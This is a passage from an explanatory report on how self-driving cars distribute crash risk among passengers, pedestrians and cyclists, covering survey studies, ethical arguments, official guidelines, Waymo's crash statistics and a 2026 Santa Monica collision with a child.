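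The collective setting made the car cautious in some situations and assertive in others. In one example of a left turn, the egoistic car went first and the collective car waited. In one merging scenario, the collective car accelerated into a narrow gap when other drivers could easily predict its path. When they were less certain, it slowed down and merged into a larger gap behind them. This suggests that whether people nearby can tell what the car will do is a better standard for assertive driving than whether the car can physically fit into the gap.

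The percentages are not reliable forecasts for real streets. Tolksdorf and colleagues set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand, because models of what people expect a self-driving car to do are still at an early stage. As in the Munich tests, the simulated traffic never reacted to the car, whereas real drivers brake, swerve or refuse to let someone in.

### Where people would put the car

The set-up of the lane example comes from a survey by Krügel and his colleague Matthias Uhl. A representative sample of 1,807 people in Germany saw a self-driving car between two other road users and chose its position. Each person saw one of 29 traffic situations and had 99 positions to choose from. The researchers varied how many people were in the neighbouring cars, whether a cyclist was on the right, and whether participants had to imagine themselves inside the self-driving car. The middle position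 made a collision least likely, and any collision would kill everyone involved.

On average, people moved the car away from the vehicle with more people in it, and moved it further as the difference in numbers grew. They did this even when they imagined being the car's passenger, although it raised their own risk. A follow-up study confirmed that people knew the middle was safest for them.

Earlier experiments in the United States had found a similar willingness to trade probability against severity. In one, a self-driving car had to endanger either five road workers or one. The chance of hitting the single worker was always 1%. When the chance for the group was also 1%, 90% of participants chose to endanger the single worker, and this share fell gradually as the chance for the group fell to 0.2%. In a version with a trolley, the single person would certainly die if endangered, while each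 of the five would have a 20% chance of dying, and 49% chose to endanger the single person. Expected deaths were one either way, so people who care about the total would be expected to split evenly.

Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving*, then surveyed almost 11,000 people in eight countries. The answers were strikingly similar across countries. The vast majority wanted a car to consider how severe a collision would be as well as how likely. The 2016 surveys had found a gap between what people approve of and what they want for themselves, but this survey did not. Participants in all eight countries gave cyclists no more room than their greater vulnerability would justify. Participants in the earlier German study had given cyclists slightly more room even though a collision was equally fatal for everyone, but the effect was small, and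 the larger study casts doubt on it.

The German survey does not establish that passengers will accept risk for strangers, because participants only moved a picture of a car and the extra danger was imaginary. The survey also asked where the car should drive, whereas the conflict in 2016 appeared when people said which car they would buy. People might choose the position that is safer for strangers and still buy a car that never takes it. Better evidence would come from an experiment in which participants lost money whenever their own car crashed, or from data on what passengers choose when companies offer them a setting.

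Critics whom Krügel cites make the more basic objection that preferring something doesn't justify it. Majorities can be prejudiced, and most participants have little experience of self-driving cars. Krügel answers that the people who share the roads should have a say in which risks are acceptable. That seems right, but those people can still be wrong about what is fair to a cyclist.

### Whether passengers should come first

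A company that carries passengers has taken responsibility for them, and they have trusted it with their lives, but it has no such relationship with pedestrians. People accept that a doctor does more for her own patients than for strangers, so perhaps a car may do more for the people inside it. There is also the practical worry, familiar from the 2016 surveys, that people will adopt safer cars more slowly if the cars don't put their passengers first.

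The comparison is flawed because a doctor who looks after her patients doesn't usually injure anyone else. A car that protects its passengers by moving closer to a cyclist endangers someone who never agreed to the risk. Goodall's *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020) argues that a person's exposure to risk should depend on how vulnerable they are, whether they took the risk voluntarily and whether they consented to it. A cyclist or pedestrian has a stronger claim to protection than a passenger on all three counts.

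In *Autonomous Vehicles, Business Ethics, and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic*, the philosopher Berkey similarly argues that people who ride in cars should bear more of the risk than cyclists and pedestrians. This is because they impose a lot of risk on others in exchange for a convenient trip, while cyclists impose little and pedestrians almost none. Berkey thinks the risks to people in different vehicles should be as equal as possible, unless an unequal division would reduce the total harm.

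One objection is that people who switch to a safer self-driving car make the roads safer for everyone, and so deserve a larger share of the benefit. Berkey would accept this if everyone could afford to switch. But if the cars mostly carry richer people, favouring their passengers would shift risk onto people who can't afford them. This concern about wealth is weaker for robotaxis, which people can use without buying a car, though it still applies if rides are expensive.

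Another objection is that carmakers already sell large SUVs, which protect the people inside but are more dangerous to everyone else. Berkey replies that this is troubling too, and that people may tolerate it because making a product safer for its buyer rarely makes it more dangerous for others. On the concern that adoption would be slower without passenger priority, he would prefer passenger priority to no self-driving cars, but he doubts that this is the real choice. Buyers who learn that a car is much safer than their old one have a good reason to want it even if it treats strangers fairly. It is still unknown whether they would buy it, and the surveys can't settle the question.

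Passengers don't really agree to a particular division of risk either, which weakens the argument from consent. Someone who hails a robotaxi doesn't know how its software weighs their safety against a cyclist's, and a child in the back seat has agreed to nothing. This is a good reason to limit how much extra risk a car may put on its passengers and to tell them about it, but not to give them priority over people outside, who have agreed to even less. Robotaxis also drive empty to their next pick-up, when they have no passengers to favour.

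### What official principles require

In 2020, an expert group set up by the European Commission recommended that self-driving cars adapt their behaviour around vulnerable road users (recommendation 5). It also called for attention to both safety and equality in how cars distribute risk over many ordinary manoeuvres (recommendation 6). According to Geisslinger and colleagues, the group regards unavoidable-crash dilemmas as an extreme case of risk management and wants vulnerable road users to have a similar level of protection to other people. Doubling a cyclist's risk to protect four motorists would be hard to reconcile with that aim. But these are only recommendations, and they don't specify how much room a car should give a cyclist.

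*Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) summarises the German ethics commission's guidelines, which protect people who do not create the risks of traffic, put human life before property, and rule out decisions based on personal attributes in a crash. They also say that whoever approves a technology that creates risk should bear more responsibility than someone who uses it. The guidelines would forbid a car to treat a cyclist's old age as a reason to move towards her. They give less guidance if the car moves towards her because the other car has four people in it, since the number of people isn't a personal attribute.

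Germany also has a binding regulation on self-driving cars, the AFGBV, but it is unclear about what counts as safe. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) found that some of the regulation's passages assume no risk at all, while others require only that there be no unreasonable risk. No car can meet the stricter standard on a street with other people. The looser one, which UN and EU rules also use, could allow all the lane positions in the worked example if p is small enough. Geisslinger and colleagues thought society should agree on the weights in a planner like theirs, but for now the choice is mainly up to the engineers who design the cars.

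## What crash records show about who is safer

US companies have to report their self-driving cars' crashes to NHTSA. To calculate a crash rate, outsiders also need to know how far the cars have driven. Only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a non-profit research organisation. Almost all the evidence on who is safer therefore comes from Waymo's cars.

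### How Waymo compares its cars with human drivers

Waymo uses a human benchmark, an estimate of how often human drivers crash over the same distance in the same areas. Waymo describes a calculation with four steps:

1. Take the police-reported crashes and the total mileage of passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates, leaving out freeways.
2. Give more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo's cars drive most, because crashes are more common in dense areas.
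3. Increase the number of injury crashes to allow for the estimated 32% that nobody reports to the police.
4. Multiply the resulting rate by the distance that Waymo's cars have driven without a human driver.

This gives the number of crashes that average human drivers would have had. Waymo compares it with the number its own cars had, whoever was at fault. The latest release, announced on 24 September 2026, covers 271.3 million driverless miles through June in five metropolitan areas. At the benchmark rate of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, human drivers would have had about 1,024. Waymo's cars had 183, or 82% fewer.

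The third step makes Waymo look better. Without it, the expected number would be about 696 and the reduction 74%. Some correction seems fair, because Waymo must report every injury crash and human drivers often report nothing, but 32% is a national estimate that may not fit these cities. The overall result doesn't depend on the correction, though, because Waymo's cars also had 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed, and Waymo makes no such correction for those.

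Critics often object that the average driver is an easy standard, since the benchmark includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Waymo replies that a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers can't be calculated because nobody knows how many miles they drive. The benchmark also isn't adjusted for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night.

### Who gained the most

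The table shows who or what was involved in the injury crashes. The last two columns give each type's share of the total.

| Injury crashes | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Share of expected total | Share of Waymo's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 9% | 4% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 6% | 5% |
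| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% | 4% | 4% |
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% | 39% | 8% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | 48% | 17% | 48% |

The reduction in injury crashes was larger for pedestrians than for road users as a whole, so crashes that injure pedestrians make up a smaller share of Waymo's injury crashes than of human drivers'. Waymo's count of seven such crashes could easily have been 3 or 14 by chance, but even 14 would be 85% below the human benchmark. For pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists combined, Waymo had 24 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 201, a reduction of 88%. The reduction for all other injury crashes was 81%.

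The airbag figures allow a comparison between people inside a Waymo and people in other vehicles. Airbags deployed in the Waymo 95% less often than the benchmark, and crashes in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle were 82% less frequent. Waymo gives both rates for four cities. Multiplying each rate by the miles driven there, then subtracting the first count from the second, gives the number of crashes in which an airbag deployed only in another vehicle.

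| Airbag crashes in four cities | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| In any vehicle | 412 | 78 | 81% |
| In the driver's own car (or the Waymo) | 286 | 13 | 95% |
| Only in another vehicle | 126 | 65 | 48% |

So the people in a Waymo gained about as much as pedestrians did, and the people in other vehicles gained least. Rear-end crashes offer a more ordinary explanation for this pattern than a car built to protect its passengers at other drivers' expense, though such a car might produce it too. IIHS found that self-driving cars hit another vehicle from behind 91% less often than human drivers and got hit from behind 40% less often (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In a rear-end crash, the front airbags are more likely to deploy in the car behind. If a fleet rarely hits anyone but still gets hit, the car behind will often be the other driver's.

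Being hit from behind doesn't clear Waymo of blame, because a car can cause a rear-end collision by cutting in or braking without good reason. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed recent crashes and found that many involved serious mistakes by other drivers. When Waymo's cars made mistakes, they were almost always too cautious, as when one stopped on a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge. This suggests that aggressive driving by Waymo's cars causes few of the crashes in its statistics.

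### Why these numbers are not personal risks

Crash counts don't show how many people were hurt, how badly, or how much time people spend walking near Waymos, and a pedestrian's risk depends on all three. Companies tell NHTSA only the worst injury in each crash, so a crash that injures four people counts the same as one that injures one. An "injury" can be a bruise or a death. Waymo had about 3 crashes with a serious or fatal injury, where 58 were expected, and 3 is too few to compare pedestrians with passengers. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to compare deaths alone.

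Passengers' risk is hard to calculate for a different reason. Waymos often drive empty between rides, when a crash can't injure anyone inside, whereas a human-driven car always has at least a driver in it. Waymo accepts that this explains part of the reduction and points out that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board. Airbag deployments are therefore good evidence that the cars crash less, but they don't give a passenger's risk per ride. To calculate that, an outsider would need to know how many miles the cars drive with passengers.

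Waymo stated in September that "at least 841 people" had avoided injuries. It calculated this figure by subtracting its own injury crashes from the expected number and assuming at least one injured person in each. The calculation included a correction for unreported crashes. Without that correction, the figure is about 513.

### Whether the pushier style shows up

Waymo confirmed in December 2025 that it had made its cars more assertive. If that made them more dangerous, newer data might show it. Subtracting Waymo's totals through March 2026, which cover 220.6 million miles, from its June release leaves the latest 50.7 million miles. Waymo's cars had 27 injury crashes over that distance, including 1 that involved a pedestrian, 2 that involved a motorcyclist and none that involved a cyclist. That is 0.53 injury crashes per million miles, down from 0.71 over the earlier 220.6 million.

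Most of this improvement probably comes from easier roads. The benchmark for the added miles is about 3.2 injury crashes per million, compared with 3.9 for the earlier ones. Los Angeles, where human drivers have a relatively low injury-crash rate, accounts for 30% of the added miles and 23% of the earlier ones. The mix also changed within the San Francisco area, where the benchmark is much lower for the added miles. Waymo's injury-crash rate was 83% below the benchmark for the added miles and 82% below it for the earlier ones.

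Revisions can also distort the subtraction. In its release notes, Waymo (2025) describes changing how it identifies injury crashes and correcting individual cases, so a difference between two releases can include reclassified old crashes. Three months is also too short to detect a danger to pedestrians. At the earlier rate, the expected number of pedestrian injury crashes was 1.4. If that rate had doubled, there would still be a 23% chance of seeing no more than one.

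A longer, more useful comparison shows that Waymo's rate of airbag crashes has fallen by half. An example on Waymo's site gives 34 in the first 71.1 million miles, or 0.48 per million, before most of the reports of pushy driving. In the 200 million miles since then, there have been about 46, or 0.23 per million. The assertive policy clearly hasn't made airbag crashes more common overall, but it could have made the fall smaller, because Waymo also changed much else about its software and started driving in new places during the same period.

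Minor crashes would be a more sensitive test because they are far more frequent. But in June 2025, just as the driving style was changing, NHTSA stopped requiring reports of many crashes with less than $1,000 of damage, and Waymo then dropped its comparison for them.

### What Waymo leaves out

Waymo's comparison counts a crash only if its car made contact with something, because police records don't list vehicles that made no contact and counting them for Waymo alone would be unfair. If a Waymo cuts in, the driver behind brakes hard, and a van hits that driver from behind, the crash doesn't count because nothing touched the Waymo. Human drivers cause crashes like this too, and the benchmark also omits those. The comparison is misleading only if Waymos cause such crashes more or less often than people do. Nobody seems to have measured that, which is a serious gap for anyone interested in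 aggressive driving.

The contact rule can also make Waymo look worse. In July 2026, a car in Los Angeles struck a pedestrian, crossed into the opposite lane and hit a Waymo, according to The Machine Record's *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard*. The pedestrian was seriously injured. Waymo classifies a crash by the worst injury in the whole sequence, so its method should count this as a serious-injury crash, even though its car did not injure the pedestrian.

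Crash records don't include near misses. SFist (2026) reported on a CNN investigation that used government records, police reports and lawsuits to describe close calls with pedestrians and cyclists. A near miss hurts nobody, but it shows that somebody lost their safety margin, and near misses happen often enough to reveal a change in driving style sooner than injuries would. But a list of close calls doesn't give a rate, and human drivers have them all the time too. Waymo could calculate a rate for its own cars from their camera footage.

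Crash statistics also omit injuries from hard braking. If a car brakes sharply without hitting anything and a passenger hits their head, Waymo's definition doesn't count it as a crash. Braking sharply for a pedestrian moves some risk from the pedestrian to the passenger, and the statistics would reflect the benefit but not the injury. The school-bus violations that NHTSA is still investigating don't add to the crash totals either, unless a car hits someone.

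The comparison also excludes freeways. SFist reported that Waymo suspended its freeway service in the Bay Area and three other places in spring 2026, after a passenger said a car had driven through an active work zone.

### Checks by outsiders

IIHS independently analyzed crashes from 2021 to 2024. After removing duplicate reports and incidents that weren't real crashes, the researchers judged that a reasonable person would have reported 22% of the remaining 736 to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same places. Their injury crash rate was 81% lower, almost the same reduction as Waymo's own analysis found.

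The results varied by city. The crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where there was little data. Streetsblog USA (2026) notes that the San Francisco figure may reflect inconsistent reporting of crashes to the police. Waymo also warns in its release notes that Californian police records miss many crashes that only damage property. Such gaps would make human drivers there look safer than they are.

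The independent study strongly supports Waymo's main claim, although it relies on the same crash reports and on mileage that Waymo supplies. IIHS itself concluded that the federal reporting system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion. Analysts have also pointed out that the cars drive only on city roads the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). The benchmark comes from the same areas, so the comparison is fair there, but it provides little evidence about how the cars would do elsewhere.

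Insurance claims are another check on safety, and they partly reflect who was responsible for a crash. Waymo cites two studies with the reinsurer Swiss Re. In the first, which covered 3.8 million miles, property damage claims were 76% less frequent than for human drivers, and there were no bodily injury claims. The second covered over 25 million miles and found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims. The reductions were still 86% and 90% when the comparison was limited to human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which have better safety features.

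These are third-party claims, which people make when they hold the other side liable for their loss, so the claims leave out many cases where a human driver ran into a Waymo. They suggest that Waymo's cars are at fault for much less harm to others. But Waymo collaborated on the research, and the published totals don't separate pedestrians from people in other cars.

No comparable evidence exists for other companies. IIHS identified 10 police-reportable crashes involving Zoox, a rival robotaxi company, and 50 involving Cruise, but couldn't calculate a rate for either without their mileage. Waymo's record may not apply to Tesla's robotaxis, because they use different software and hardware. Tesla's figures for supervised driving wouldn't show how safe its robotaxis are without a human supervising, since a supervisor can step in to prevent a crash.

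### Whether a lower total is enough

The engineer Philip Koopman and the law professor William Widen argue that a lower total of injuries does not excuse a company for transferring risk to vulnerable people. Suppose human drivers in a city injure 80 people in cars and 20 pedestrians each year, and self-driving cars would injure 20 people in cars and 40 pedestrians. The total falls from 100 to 60, but twice as many pedestrians get hurt, and they receive nothing in return. Koopman and Widen's position is reasonable, especially if the company could make its cars safer for pedestrians by accepting slower trips.

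Waymo's figures are very different from this example. Its cars had 7 injury crashes with pedestrians, compared with a benchmark of 93 for human drivers over the same miles. If Waymo's cars had transferred risk to pedestrians, the count would have been above 93. Injury crashes with cyclists and motorcyclists were also far below their benchmarks. Unless the uncounted harms are very large, Waymo's cars have made the streets safer for all three groups than human drivers would have over the same miles.

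The argument still matters for two reasons. First, a group's average can hide a shift in risk from some members to others. Children near schools or people in wheelchairs could face more danger from a Waymo than from a human driver while other pedestrians face much less, and seven crashes are too few to tell. Second, versions of Waymo's software can be compared with each other as well as with human drivers. If a cautious version would have injured 5 pedestrians and a pushier one 7, switching to the pushier version would have saved passengers time but injured two more pedestrians, even though both versions would have injured over 90% fewer pedestrians than human drivers.

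Robotaxis might also add traffic. Whether Waymo's cars reduce crashes depends on how many of their miles replace human driving, so Waymo uses the wrong threshold when it replies that total driving would have to rise by more than 80% before crashes increased. At Waymo's current crash rates, injury crashes fall overall if at least 18% of its miles replace human driving, and pedestrian injury crashes fall if at least 8% do. If every passenger would otherwise have walked or taken a bus that was running anyway, even a very safe car would add to pedestrians' risk. Waymo probably meets both thresholds, since many of its passengers would otherwise have taken an Uber or driven.

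### The child in Santa Monica

On the morning of 23 January 2026, a Waymo struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives a preliminary account based on video. The car had just dropped off a passenger and was empty. It was passing a queue of five vehicles in the opposite lane at 17 mph. The girl had got out of the last vehicle and crossed quickly between that vehicle and a large SUV. The car braked but hit her. She had minor injuries and did not need an ambulance.

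Waymo said in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that its car detected her as soon as she began to emerge and slowed to under 6 mph before contact. According to its model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. Koopman replied in Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) that safety depends on more than quick reactions. Young drivers have faster reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records, because judgement and experience matter too.

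The disagreement is about whether to take the car's speed as given. Waymo's comparison does, because it starts when the girl appears. A careful driver who saw children, a crossing guard and a line of stopped vehicles might have slowed down before anyone stepped out. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) opened an investigation into whether the car showed appropriate caution in those surroundings.

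A rough calculation shows how much a small difference in speed could matter. For a car that brakes at a constant rate b over a distance d,

(speed at impact)² = (starting speed)² − 2bd

The car slowed from 17 mph to 6 mph, so 2bd was 17² − 6² = 253 mph². The square root of 253 is 15.9, so with the same braking over the same distance, a car that started at 15 mph would have stopped before reaching her. But it would also have arrived slightly later, when she would have been somewhere else in the road, so nobody can be sure it would have missed her.

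The Waymo was driving well below the 25 mph speed limit at that spot, but a 15 mph school zone had ended only about 40 feet earlier. Continuing at 15 mph would have delayed the empty car by less than two seconds over the next 100 metres.
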